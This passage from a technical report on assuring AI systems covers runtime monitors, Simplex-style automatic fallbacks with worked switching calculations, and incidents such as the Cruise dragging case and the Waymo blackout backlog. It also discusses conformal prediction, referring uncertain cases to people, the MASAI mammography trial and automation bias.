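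The runway results support this advice for ordinary images, where the distribution monitor was barely better than chance. The noise and tape tests support a narrower use, detecting a dirty, broken or badly out-of-focus camera. Engineers can test this directly by damaging a camera in known ways. They could reasonably give a distribution monitor credit for catching the faults they have tested, but not the AI's errors in general.

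Where the ODD is hard to check automatically, Adelard suggests a narrower one that is easier to monitor. For example, instead of requiring "good visibility", an operator could allow the runway detector only when the airport's instruments measure a visibility of at least 5 kilometres. This would rule out some flights on which the detector would have worked. At the extreme, an operator could allow only inputs it had already tested, but AI is often used because it can generalise to new cases.

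### Checking the model and its outputs

Error monitors detect what matters more directly, but many depend on the model they are checking. Adelard warns that a model's confidence value is at best an approximation, and that engineers should not treat it as a probability or use it to calculate reliability. If a network reports 99% confidence, an engineer can't assume it will be wrong one time in 100.

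Valentin and colleagues looked for a better internal signal in another runway model. They broke down its internal representation of images into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns behaved the same way across images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and the researchers took these to represent features of the runway itself, such as edges and markings. They attributed the others to style, such as haze or colour. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns, mostly runway ones, to check whether the model has detected enough of the features it needs.

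Given one image that the model could handle and one that it could not, the monitor would rank them correctly about 96% of the time. This result is promising but comes from an artificial dataset. The figure also doesn't measure the residual hazard or the loss of availability, which depend on where engineers set the threshold and how often images the model can't handle occur.

A monitor can also check a model's outputs over time. In *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025), a simulated car used a neural network to detect pedestrians. A separate monitor checked that once the network identified a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, it kept detecting that person with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In one run, glare from a low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because the network had lost someone it was tracking.

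The network failed in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, though a sample of that size is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. Yang and Wang used the monitor's own rule to define a failure, so the test may have missed dangerous errors that the rule does not cover.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the network had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose a rule that a real pedestrian must never receive such a label. But a monitor in a moving car could apply the rule only if another system had already recognised the pedestrian. Output checks can catch outputs that contradict each other or break a known physical limit, but not errors that are consistent and plausible.

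### What a monitor must specify

A monitor is useful only if its alarm leads to a response in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, lists what designers should specify for each condition they monitor: the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the alarm. Designers should also specify what happens when the monitor itself fails.

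Suppose an air taxi uses a person detector like the German one, which works only above 20 metres. The aircraft descends at 2 metres per second, and its height reading can be up to 3 metres too high. The designers could write this specification:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The aircraft is at least 20 metres up, where the detector works |
| Signal | Height above ground, updated 10 times a second |
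| Threshold | A reading of 25 metres |
| Response | Stop relying on the detector and pause the descent |
| Deadline | 1 second |
| Authority | The pilot confirms that the pad is clear |
| Failure of the monitor | If no new reading arrives for 0.3 seconds, respond as if the aircraft had reached the threshold |

When the reading is 25 metres, the true height may be only 22 metres. That leaves 2 metres, or one second of descent, which sets the deadline. If the aircraft needs longer than that to stop descending, the designers have to raise the threshold or slow the descent. Pausing is safe only if the aircraft has enough power to hover, so the choice of response needs its own hazard analysis.

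The threshold also determines how many false alarms people receive. In the runway experiment, about three out of four rejections were false alarms, and Adelard points out that operators may start to ignore a sensor that raises too many, including its genuine alarms. Designers should still keep the record of alarms that turned out to be harmless, because a rising number can indicate that a safety margin is shrinking and can help reveal slow changes in the inputs that would not be visible in any single image.

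Monitors can fail by losing their signal, using old data or applying the wrong threshold. The 0.3-second rule handles a lost signal as the train brake does, by treating silence as an order to stop. It doesn't catch a frozen sensor that keeps sending "40 metres" while the aircraft descends. The designers could catch this by comparing the reading with a second, independent height sensor and pausing the descent if the two disagree.

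## Switching to an automatic fallback

The air taxi in the last example responds to an alarm by pausing its descent and waiting for a pilot. A car that is about to hit a wall has no time to wait, so it needs a second controller that takes over automatically. Engineers use the term "runtime assurance" for the combination of a monitor and an automatic response.

### Four parts

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced as a safe way to run an experimental controller. It has four parts:

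- an AI or other complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify;
- a simple controller that engineers can verify, which may do no more than brake to a halt;
- a monitor, which engineers can also verify;
- a switch that passes on the commands of one controller at a time.

The AI is in control nearly all the time, but the safety argument depends on the other three parts. Engineers have to show that the monitor will react in time and that the simple controller can keep the system safe from that point, but they don't have to show that the AI never gives a dangerous command.

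Simplex leaves the AI more freedom than a cap does, because it allows any command that the simple controller can still recover from. A cap blocks every command beyond a fixed limit, even when the command would be harmless at that moment.

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations published by NASA, adds that the protection should be simpler than the system it watches. Conditions that disable that system must not also disable the monitor. The protection must also create no hazards of its own, which is harder than it sounds.

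In some designs, the monitor disconnects the AI and there is no second controller to take over. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023), this design assumes that losing the function matters less than getting wrong results from it. That is often true of a factory cart but not of an aircraft, because something else must fly it once the AI is disconnected.

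### The switching rule

The monitor only has to calculate whether the simple controller could still bring the system to a safe state, not whether the AI is right.

Call a state *recoverable* if the simple controller, taking over in that state, can keep the system safe from then on. At each check, the monitor leaves the AI in control only if every state the AI could bring about before the simple controller could next take effect is recoverable. Otherwise it switches immediately. In symbols, let *x* be the current state, *T* the longest time before the simple controller could take effect if the monitor waited for the next check, and *R* the set of recoverable states. The AI keeps control only if

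Reach(*x*, *T*) ⊆ *R*

where Reach(*x*, *T*) contains every state that the AI could produce within time *T*, whatever it did.

The words "from then on" exclude states that are safe only temporarily. A drone that can hover for two minutes on its remaining battery is safe for two minutes, but its state is recoverable only if it can also land in that time. The system must also start in a recoverable state, because the rule can't make a system safe if it is already unrecoverable at startup.

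Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller can brake at 5 m/s². The monitor checks the car ten times a second, and the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond. Braking can therefore start up to 0.5 seconds after the last check that the car passes. In the worst case, the AI accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout that time.

1. In 0.5 seconds, the car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
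2. Braking to a halt from 21 m/s takes 21² ÷ (2 × 5) = 44.1 metres.
3. The monitor must therefore switch when the obstacle is 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres away, or about 54 metres.

For speed *v*, acceleration *a*, braking *b* and delay *T*, the switching distance is

*d* = *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² ÷ 2*b*

A designer who used only the ordinary braking distance from 20 m/s would calculate 40 metres. In the worst case, the car would still be travelling at about 12 m/s when it hit the obstacle.

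Sensor errors increase the switching distance. If the speed reading can be 0.5 m/s too low, the car may be doing 20.5 m/s, which raises the switching distance to 56.7 metres. If the distance reading can also be 1 metre too high, the monitor has to switch at a reading of 57.7 metres.

The result depends heavily on what the simple controller can do. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 3 m/s²:

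| Speed | Switching distance, dry road | Switching distance, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 17 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 54 m | 84 m |
| 30 m/s | 111 m | 175 m |

If the designers assumed a dry road and it rained, the car would switch to the fallback at 54 metres and could hit the obstacle at about 13 m/s. The monitor and the switch would have worked correctly, but the fallback would have been too weak to stop the car in time.

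The monitor must also detect the obstacle from far enough away. If it can guarantee detection only within 40 metres, the car has to stay below about 16.7 m/s (60 km/h). If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car doing 20 m/s, no switching rule will help, because the state is unrecoverable before the monitor can react. Preventing this requires a lower speed wherever people might step out.

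### An aviation standard

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out a version of this design for drones. It adds a fifth part, an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor and the fallback use them. For example, the input manager can reject a compass reading of 400 degrees, or compare several sensors with each other and with a model of how the aircraft moves.

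Like the nuclear rules, the standard separates the limit of safe behaviour from the threshold at which the protection acts, which lies inside that limit. Crossing the limit counts as a failure of the whole protection system. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, the fallback takes over. If the fallback brings the aircraft back inside the threshold, the AI can resume control. If it can only hold the aircraft between the threshold and the limit, the aircraft is still safe and the fallback stays in control.

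Designers also have to work out the conditions in which the protection applies, which are those where at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one fallback can deal with it. Suppose a drone's monitor works in any weather, but its only fallback is to fly home by satellite navigation. The drone then has no protection in a street where tall buildings block the signal. The standard forbids designers from relying on the protection outside these conditions.

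Several other provisions deal with the switch itself. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and must make sure that changing controllers doesn't jolt the aircraft dangerously. They should also set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent "chattering", which is rapid switching back and forth because the AI keeps steering towards the threshold and the fallback keeps steering away. One remedy is to require a wider margin for returning control to the AI than for switching to the fallback.

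A major attraction of an automatic fallback is that a company can improve the AI after certification without certifying everything again. This would help because any change to a trained model can alter its behaviour on every input. But a new version might trigger the fallback more often, and each activation is another chance for the fallback to fail, as with the extra reactor trips in the turbine example. ASTM International also advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor AI.

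The trusted parts don't get easier to certify. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues point out in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that the design can lower the assurance level the complex function needs, but the monitor must meet the highest level the function requires.

### Taking control from a pilot

The standard's main example is an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which has been in service for years and, in crewed aircraft, involves no AI. The system monitors the aircraft's position and movement, flies a recovery manoeuvre if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. The pilot is the untrusted controller, because even a licensed pilot may occasionally be disoriented or unconscious.

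The US Air Force has fitted such a system to its F-16s, and engineers have adapted the idea to light aircraft and drones. Brat and Pai count it among the successful uses of runtime assurance and describe a version that warns the pilot first, then takes over if the pilot doesn't respond. Fenn and colleagues find the evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation "compelling" but have several doubts about extending it to AI.

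Automatic fallback suits the problem of avoiding ground collisions unusually well. Hills don't move, so a computer can predict a collision from the aircraft's path and the shape of the ground. Climbing is nearly always the right response, and the aircraft only has to climb briefly. The system can also wait until the last moment to take over, so pilots can fly low on purpose without constant interruptions.

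This protection would need little change if an AI replaced the pilot, because the calculation depends on what the aircraft can do, not on who is flying it. But the system guards against only one hazard. It wouldn't stop an AI from flying into another aircraft or running out of fuel, and each of those hazards would need its own monitor and fallback.

### Degraded modes

A fallback can be a degraded mode, in which the system keeps working with less speed, range or authority. This can be safer than a complete stop and reduces availability less.

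*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a design from the aerospace company Collins for an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Other monitors estimate the same distance using satellite positioning, conventional image processing and accumulated acceleration measurements. The system uses the estimate with the highest confidence, and can command the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt.

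Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to increase. In the car example, halving the speed from 20 to 10 m/s cuts the switching distance from 54 to 17 metres, so a reading that would require an emergency stop at the higher speed may need no further action at the lower one. Slowing down also reduces unnecessary halts on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is a hazard to others.

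To test the design, the Collins team deliberately trained the network badly, for instance only on morning images, and ran it in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This demonstration did not measure a failure rate, but the method is good because it tests the protection against an AI that is actually unreliable.

Designers have to check that a degraded mode is acceptable for as long as it might last. Fenn and colleagues call one kind of reduced service a "limp home" capability, and note that whether it is acceptable depends partly on how often the system will need it. A car limited to 30 km/h may be fine for the last kilometre to a garage. If fog keeps the car in that mode for half the winter, the mode has become normal operation and needs to be analysed for safety as normal operation.

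### Can the trusted parts stay simple?

Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the AI. They can for an aircraft on a taxiway, because satellite positioning gives an independent measure of its location. It is much harder when the AI's job is to recognise things.

Fenn and colleagues set out what current aviation rules would require if the protection had to meet level A, the highest assurance level. The AI would still have to reach at least level C, the monitor would have to detect every AI failure that matters under all operating conditions, and no AI failure could be allowed to disable the monitor. They think that separating the monitor from the AI may meet the third requirement, but they doubt that anyone can meet the other two, partly because engineers can hardly design a monitor for inputs that nobody expected.

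The first objection is about rules, which regulators can change. The second is more fundamental, but it applies mainly to monitors that try to detect errors in the AI. The ground collision system monitors the aircraft instead, so it covers any pilot error that would fly the aircraft into the ground. The best candidates for runtime assurance are therefore hazards that show up in a few physical measurements early enough for a fallback to work.

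Choosing a fallback can also require judgement. A drone in trouble might hover, land or fly home, and the best choice depends on the wind, the battery and what is underneath. If that decision needs AI, the fallback still depends on the technology it was meant to replace.

### Letting the monitor use the AI's output

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the excessive caution of simple monitors. They build on their earlier design, Perception Simplex, which protects a self-driving car when its AI fails to see an obstacle. A conventional program looks for obstacles using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The program is guaranteed to detect any obstacle *x* metres away that is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* are constants that depend on the sensor and the program's settings. This determines the detection range, and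 therefore the maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

The program can detect an object but not which lane it is in, and its only response is a full stop, so it may brake hard for a vehicle parked in the next lane. The AI's lane detector could prevent this, but safety standards normally keep unverified AI output out of the trusted layer because the error that the monitor is supposed to catch might otherwise make the monitor wrong too.

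As an exception, the new design lets the monitor use the output of an AI function that is independent of the one being monitored. Two functions are independent if neither feeds into the other, directly or through other functions. Engineers check this by drawing a diagram of which functions feed into which.

| AI function | May the monitor of the obstacle detector use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lane detection | Yes | It is on a separate branch |
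| Image processing that feeds the obstacle detector | No | One fault could mislead both the detector and its monitor |
| Route planning that uses detected obstacles | No | It would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover |

Bansal and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the car remains protected if the obstacle detector fails but the lane detector works. If both fail, neither version guarantees safety, and the new one is somewhat riskier. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error leads to an unsafe action, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error also misleads the monitor. The last column uses invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, respectively.

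| Design | Chance of an unsafe action when both fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 92% |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 56% |

How much this matters depends on how often lane and obstacle detection fail at the same time, which the proof doesn't cover. They are on separate branches of the diagram but use the same sensors, so glare could make both fail. Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails and that lane detection is correct. They argue that a self-driving car needs correct lanes anyway, just as it needs working brakes. That is reasonable, but with this design, a lane error that might otherwise only have made the car drift can also hide an obstacle from the monitor.

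They tested the idea in a simulator by making the AI overlook a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each design and position:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the car's lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

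When the obstacle was beside the lane, the monitor with lane information could often just release the accelerator. Completed routes rose from one to seven, which is a large improvement, but ten runs are too few to measure it precisely. A run also ended as soon as the car stopped completely, whereas a real car might then have driven on. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, neither protected design completed a route, because stopping was the correct response.

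Through a second link, the monitor sends the AI the constraint that a dangerous plan breaks, so the AI can propose another plan before the monitor overrides it. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it; otherwise, the simple controller takes over. In a different simulator, this let the car complete 29 of 39 runs. The team could not test the two links together because the first simulator's driving model could not accept constraints. The guarantee also assumes stationary obstacles, so it doesn't yet cover a child running into the road.

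### When the protection causes the harm

A controller that can override another also adds a new way to crash. Ground collision avoidance software can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots to pull it away from the ground. MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX, could also move the controls without a command, and in the two 737 MAX crashes it pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

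MCAS contained no AI and was not designed to F3269, but two of that standard's requirements are directly relevant to it. Designers must check all incoming data for consistency, and a fallback may act only on data that have passed this check. A single sensor provides no second reading for comparison, so a designer following these rules would have needed another source for the same measurement or some other way to detect a false reading.

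The case also shows that a protection system needs targets for how often it acts wrongly and how often it fails to act. If acting wrongly could be catastrophic, as with an unnecessary dive near the ground, designers have to make it as rare as any other catastrophic failure. They can also limit how far and how often the system can move the controls, so that a pilot can always counteract it.

The fallback in the Cruise accident of 2 October 2023 was to pull over out of traffic, which is usually sensible. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then the self-driving unit of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her. According to the recall filing that Cruise sent to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over when it should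 have stayed where it was. Cruise said the car moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her with it. She was injured but survived.

General Motors commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reports that Exponent found three errors that led the car to keep moving. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and estimated its own position incorrectly.

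The car could stop in its lane or pull over. Both were reasonable fallbacks, and pulling over is normally safer, but here it was the wrong choice. Choosing correctly depended on perception, which had just failed. Staying still after any possible contact with a person would have required much less information. This would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a harmless bump, but that is much less serious than dragging someone along the road.

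NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* acknowledges that a Cruise vehicle pulling over after a collision could increase the risk of injury. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, and the November recall covered the software of 950 vehicles. Pulling over was another driving manoeuvre and needed its own hazard analysis, but the designers had treated it as the safe end of an accident.

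### When a whole fleet falls back at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask a remote worker to confirm that they can proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog and some cars held up traffic while they waited.

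In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the first signals failed at about noon and that its cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual level, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and workers had to retrieve the car in the rest. Some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion.

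Waymo knew of two cases where emergency workers had moved a car themselves. At a hearing three weeks after the power cut, its representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Stopping to request remote confirmation is a sensible fallback for a single car, but the power cut made many cars send requests to the same group of workers at once. As a hypothetical example, if workers can answer 30 requests a minute and a power cut raises requests from 10 to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute, leaving 300 cars stopped in the road after ten minutes. Waymo acknowledged that it had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and was now adjusting them to suit its larger fleet.

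Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. A system that treats each car as independent may be unable to work out that order. A safety analysis of a single car would not have revealed the blocking or the queue.

Waymo has added a fleet-wide monitor that triggers an internal alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly rise. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This reduces the backlog by relying more on the AI when the roads are most disordered. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the AI can handle it, but Waymo hasn't published how many would have gone wrong without a confirmation.

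The switching rule also applies to the fleet. Suspending service is a fallback, and it works best while the cars can still reach a place to park. On the day of the power cut, Waymo did not suspend service until almost an hour after the requests surged.

The California Public Utilities Commission later asked Waymo how it protects passengers and the public during major disruptions. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's expansion in August. San Diego's transit agency, citing the power cut, had objected that stalled cars might block its trolley tracks, but commission staff replied that road safety was a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. In November, the state ordered Waymo off California's freeways over an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the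 order to encounters with construction zones, a different problem from the power cut.

Cars have continued to get stuck. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams in a November storm because they could not get through flooded streets. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. A stationary electric car still uses its battery, so a fallback that begins by stopping the car also has to get it off the road before the battery is empty.

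## Referring uncertain cases to people

When Waymo's cars were uncertain about a dark traffic light, they requested help from a remote worker. Similarly, many AI systems in medicine and finance answer the cases they seem able to handle and pass the rest to a person, which engineers call abstention. A scan or a loan application can usually wait, so, unlike in a car, the fallback doesn't have to act within a second. But the AI has to identify which cases to refer, and the person has to decide them correctly.

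### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases that the AI answers by itself. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors among those answers and more work for people. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 X-rays a week and gets 100 of them wrong. The hospital sorts the X-rays by the AI's confidence and refers the least confident ones first. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Coverage | X-rays referred | Errors among the AI's own answers | Error rate of those answers |
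|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 40 | 0.44% |
| 60% | 4,000 | 10 | 0.17% |

The first 1,000 referrals include 60 errors, or one for about every 17 X-rays. The next 3,000 include only 30, or one in 100. The AI was highly confident about the last ten errors, so the hospital would have to refer every X-ray to be sure of referring them.

How far to go depends on what a review costs and what an error costs. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *L* the cost of an uncorrected error, and *r* the share of errors that reviewers correct. Referring a case is worthwhile if the chance that the AI is wrong about it is greater than

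*c* ÷ (*rL*)

If a review costs £10, an error costs £1,000 and reviewers correct 80% of errors, a hospital should refer any case with more than a 1.25% chance of error. If an error costs £100,000, the threshold falls to 0.0125%. This calculation ignores right answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. It also requires the actual probability of error. The AI's confidence value is not that probability, so the hospital has to check how often the AI was wrong at each confidence level in past cases.

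### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a model takes a photograph of skin and gives each of three diagnoses (harmless mole, melanoma or another skin cancer) a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. A hospital has 999 past cases with confirmed diagnoses, none of which it used to train the model. For each new patient, it wants a list of possible diagnoses that omits the right one no more than 5% of the time.

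1. For each past case, subtract the model's figure for the confirmed diagnosis from 1. A high score means that the model gave little weight to the truth.
2. Sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 950th smallest score as the threshold, because (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, calculate the same score for each of the three diagnoses, and list every diagnosis that scores 0.85 or less. These are the diagnoses to which the model gives at least 0.15.
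5. If the list contains one diagnosis, report it. Otherwise, refer the patient to a doctor.

If the model assigns the three diagnoses probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, only the first is on the list and the system answers. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, the first two are on the list and a doctor decides. For *n* past cases and an error target α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), with the position rounded up to a whole number.

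The list is guaranteed to include the right diagnosis at least 95% of the time if the new patient resembles the past ones. In that case, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 scores. The score falls within the threshold if it takes one of the first 950 places, which has a probability of 950 ÷ 1,000, or 95%.

This argument holds even if the model is poor and its figures are not probabilities. A useless model would still meet the 95% target, but its lists would usually contain all three diagnoses and nearly every patient would go to a doctor.

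The argument requires the new and past cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new camera or a different group of patients can break this assumption. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar shift in the data when researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 British screening sites, without affecting anyone's care. They had to recalibrate the threshold. The system did not use conformal prediction, but a conformal threshold would have been open to the same problem. A hospital could look for such shifts with an out-of-distribution detector, though it would have the usual weaknesses of those detectors.

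Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all patients. Suppose the lists include the right diagnosis for 99% of patients in the easiest nine-tenths of cases and 59% in the hardest tenth. The average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, so the system meets its target. Among 10,000 patients, it would miss the diagnosis in 90 of the 9,000 easy cases and 410 of the 1,000 hard ones. If the patients in the hardest tenth all had dark skin, the guarantee would hide a serious failure.

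The hospital can calibrate separately for each group if it knows in advance which groups matter and has enough cases from each. A 5% target needs at least 19 past cases per group, and a target of one in 1,000 needs at least 999. At these minimums, the threshold is the highest score in the group, which can make the lists very long.

People can also misread what the 5% refers to. Suppose a simpler system decides only between "cancer" and "no cancer", and for 400 of 1,000 patients it lists both. Those 400 lists can't be wrong, so all 50 errors that the target allows can be among the 600 patients the system answers by itself, an error rate of 8.3%. A hospital that wants a 5% error rate among the AI's own answers has to measure that rate directly.

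### Referral by risk in breast screening

The best evidence for referral comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which referred mammograms by risk rather than by uncertainty. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that low- and intermediate-risk examinations went to one radiologist and high-risk examinations went to two. The radiologists saw the software's findings as they read.

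*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis excluded 19. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that are diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The table combines these results with the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and the detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

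| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial's designers had decided beforehand to accept a rise in interval cancers of up to 20%. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met this standard. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the data are also compatible with a rise of up to 18%.

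The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret because screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have harmed anyone (overdiagnosis). Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

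MASAI still shows that a health service can use AI to decide where its experts should focus and save nearly half their reading time, apparently without missing more cancers. The trial used one AI system in one country. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test an AI that clears women by itself. It also cannot separate the effect of the referrals from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's findings.

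### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The radiologists in MASAI were "in the loop", since a person decided every case. Many referral systems give people a smaller role. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, separates three levels:

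| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves every decision | Health insurance claims |
| Human on the loop | Steps in periodically or when necessary, for instance when the AI's confidence is low | A chatbot that passes frustrated customers to staff |
| Human in command | Decides how much autonomy the AI has, sets its guardrails and manages its overall effect | AI agents that act with little supervision |

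An AI that refers only its uncertain cases to a person has a human on the loop. That person never sees the confident answers, so they can't catch the errors among them, however skilled they are.

Terms for human oversight have no fixed meaning. Adelard uses "human in command" for the most comprehensive form of oversight, in which the AI performs only specified tasks and only when someone asks it to. The Financial Stability Board uses the same term for supervision from a distance. A company that promises a "human in command" could mean almost opposite things, so a customer or regulator would need to ask which actions a person approves. Adelard expects a human in the loop to be the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, and its stricter version of "human in command" to be used for the most critical tasks or during trials of a new system.

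### Do people catch the errors?

In the MASAI trial, most mammograms went to a single radiologist, who could see that the software had rated them low risk. If the software missed a cancer, only that radiologist could still catch it at that screening.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment, published in July 2026, in which ten British screening readers read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

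This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and ignore evidence against it. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) distinguishes errors of omission, where people miss something because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where they follow bad advice. The mammogram readers were much better at resisting false alarms. For healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, they were right 39% of the time with AI and 21% without it.

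The fall in sensitivity is large, but the experiment was small, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in practice. All ten readers also worked without AI first, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two rounds. On images where the AI had missed a cancer, eye tracking recorded only a slight drop in the readers' fixations, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. The fall in sensitivity is compatible with MASAI's result, since AI can help readers with most cancers and still make them worse on the few it misses.

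Bad advice from AI can mislead even people who have had training about it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course was not enough to prevent this, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every doctor had taken it.

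Warnings about particular cases seem more useful. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each piece of advice, a traffic light and an accuracy rating that the researchers calculated using three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the warnings together, so it doesn't show which part worked. Such a rating would also falsely reassure doctors if all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

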